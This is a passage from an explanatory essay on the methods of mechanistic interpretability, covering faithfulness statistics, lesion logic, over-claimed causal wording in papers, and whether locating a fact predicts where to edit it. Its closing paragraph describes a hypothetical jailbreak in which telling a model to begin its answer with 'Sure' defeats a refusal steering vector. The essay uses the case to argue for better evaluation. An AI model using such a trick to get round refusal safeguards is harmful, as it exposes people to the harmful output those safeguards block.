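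The formula only holds if the evaluator chose n beforehand. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the numbers look good, which makes chance successes more likely. Asiaee therefore uses margins that remain valid however often researchers check the results. The simplest version widens the margin after 2,000 tests to 0.070. A better version tests each candidate value m for the average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rejects any m at which the gambler does. When Asiaee tested circuits for the Mary and John task, the scores varied little from prompt to prompt, and this method reduced the margin to about 0.005.

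An evaluator may concentrate on interventions that are likely to expose failures, as long as they weight the results to match the declared distribution. If one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the declared distribution but 40% of the tests, each of those tests gets a weight of 1/4 in the average.

Measured agreement between a simplified network and the original can depend heavily on the declared distribution of interventions. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and compared the simplified network with the original while swapping values between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed on only 68.9%. A report of "99% faithful" would therefore mislead readers if it left out the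 10% chance of swapping.

For circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, patching recovered an average of 95.9% to 97.2% of the clean behaviour. The score counts anything above 100% as 100%, so it can't detect the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee stresses that a precise average doesn't show that the metric or the circuit captures the right causal structure.

### From effects to functions

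A researcher can measure an effect perfectly and still misjudge what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a classic computer chip, whose workings engineers understand completely. In one experiment they removed single transistors from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still run each of three video games, including Donkey Kong. The chip needed some transistors for only one of the games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. But by the usual logic of lesion studies, a neuroscientist might call one that was needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

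Each removal satisfied Woodward's conditions, and the conclusion that the game couldn't run without the transistor was true. The mistake was to infer the transistor's function from three behaviours. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a case where inferring function from damage works. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. The inference works because a video card is a separate part with one job, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

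An interchange intervention would have tested the function more directly. If a group of transistors adds two numbers, replacing its result with one from another calculation should make the chip continue with that other sum. The Donkey Kong hypothesis doesn't predict this. Even then, a claim about how a network does a task without intervention assumes that the copied value didn't activate a hidden pathway and that no other algorithm predicts the same outputs.

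*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a network's activations, from its content, such as positive sentiment. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. A successful patch shows that the vehicle affects the output, but not what its content is.

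In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher finds a direction using honest texts that are also more formal than the dishonest ones. Either "honesty" or "formality" fits the direction until the researcher adds informal honest texts and formal lies. The claim that the model represents honesty would be stronger with evidence that the direction affects behaviour in the same way across different kinds of text, and that changing it combines with other interventions as a causal model predicts.

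### How often papers claim more than they tested

Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the method's rung on Pearl's causal ladder with the rung implied by the claim's wording. They classed "correlates with" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The most common mismatch was a patching result described as the mechanism. The share was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

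These figures reflect vocabulary more than error. Joshi and colleagues counted "may encode" as "encodes", and when they dropped cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. A language model made the original classification, and seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately. The ladder is also an awkward measure here. "Encodes" does claim more than a patching experiment shows, but the missing evidence is about content, and a counterfactual test on one prompt wouldn't supply it.

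Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers, selected to cover four kinds of method, stated their identification assumptions. These are the conditions under which the evidence supports a causal claim, for instance that a patch doesn't activate parallel circuits. None of the papers had a section on such assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partially. The other two were critiques of existing methods, including one by Makelov and colleagues on misleading directions.

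Lin and Liu say that none of the ten papers contained a test that could have falsified the paper's own assumptions. That seems too harsh on Wang and colleagues, who searched for sets of attention heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete and published the failures they found. Their search tested an assumption, though they didn't label it as one.

In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Again, they found no sections on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because abstracts don't normally mention them. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the readers. The readers' agreement on this question was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the stricter rule, two of seven patching papers made the substitution,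 compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the published warnings about misleading patches.

They propose that conferences ask for five things:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
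4. For each core assumption, the paper provides a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The assumptions would be that the circuit includes every route by which the model identifies the right name, that patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Listing these assumptions might have prompted someone to look for dormant directions before Makelov and colleagues found them.

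Lin and Liu borrow the practice from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions behind it. This hasn't ended disputes among economists, but it has made clear what they disagree about. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might state their assumptions in stock phrases, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from checklists. The fourth requirement, a test on the network being studied, matters most because authors can't copy it from another paper as they could a list of assumptions. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims and present their work as engineering.

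### Control without explanation

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. The researchers used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts on which it gave the right answer, such as the country a university is in. To locate each fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, restored the clean MLP activations in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability of the right answer came back. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false answer instead.

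The layers that tracing identified as important were no better places to edit. The correlation between the tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works almost everywhere. Its average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The connection was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that the tracing used.

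Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry the information about a fact, whereas an editor wants to know which weight change will alter the answer. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what others contribute. In Woodward's terms, the two experiments manipulate different variables, so a result about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Makelov and colleagues later proposed a more specific explanation, that an edit can work through a direction the layer doesn't normally use.

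If editing works without an accurate account of where facts are stored, perhaps interpretability researchers should aim for useful results and worry less about mechanisms. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a similar view in December 2025. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks.

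This view is strongest when later use resembles the tests. A company that wants its model to write shorter answers can try a steering vector on a random sample of its users' requests, measure the benefits and side effects, and keep checking after release. It can then state how reliable the vector is, with a margin of error, without knowing whether the vector represents concision. The pragmatic approach also encourages modest claims. In Joshi and colleagues' audit, 35% of the claims in a typical applied paper were worded more strongly than the method supported, compared with 64% in a typical paper on finding circuits.

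Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that fail on unfamiliar kinds of data, steering vectors that become unreliable outside the conditions in which researchers developed them, and edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. In their view, causal theory can predict such failures by specifying which variations in the data a method must be exposed to. They concede that nobody has yet made such predictions in advance and confirmed them on real deployments.

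Which side is right depends largely on where the new inputs come from. If a vector is used to make answers concise, next month's requests will probably resemble this month's, and monitoring will reveal any drift. But when a vector is used to make a model refuse harmful requests, some users search deliberately for prompts on which it fails, so a sample of past requests doesn't represent the ones that matter. Suppose the vector causes refusal only by making the model more likely to begin its answer with an apology. It might work on every harmful request in the test set and fail as soon as a user tells the model to start with "Sure". The success rate on the test set wouldn't reveal this weakness, but patching the path from the vector to the first word of the answer could.
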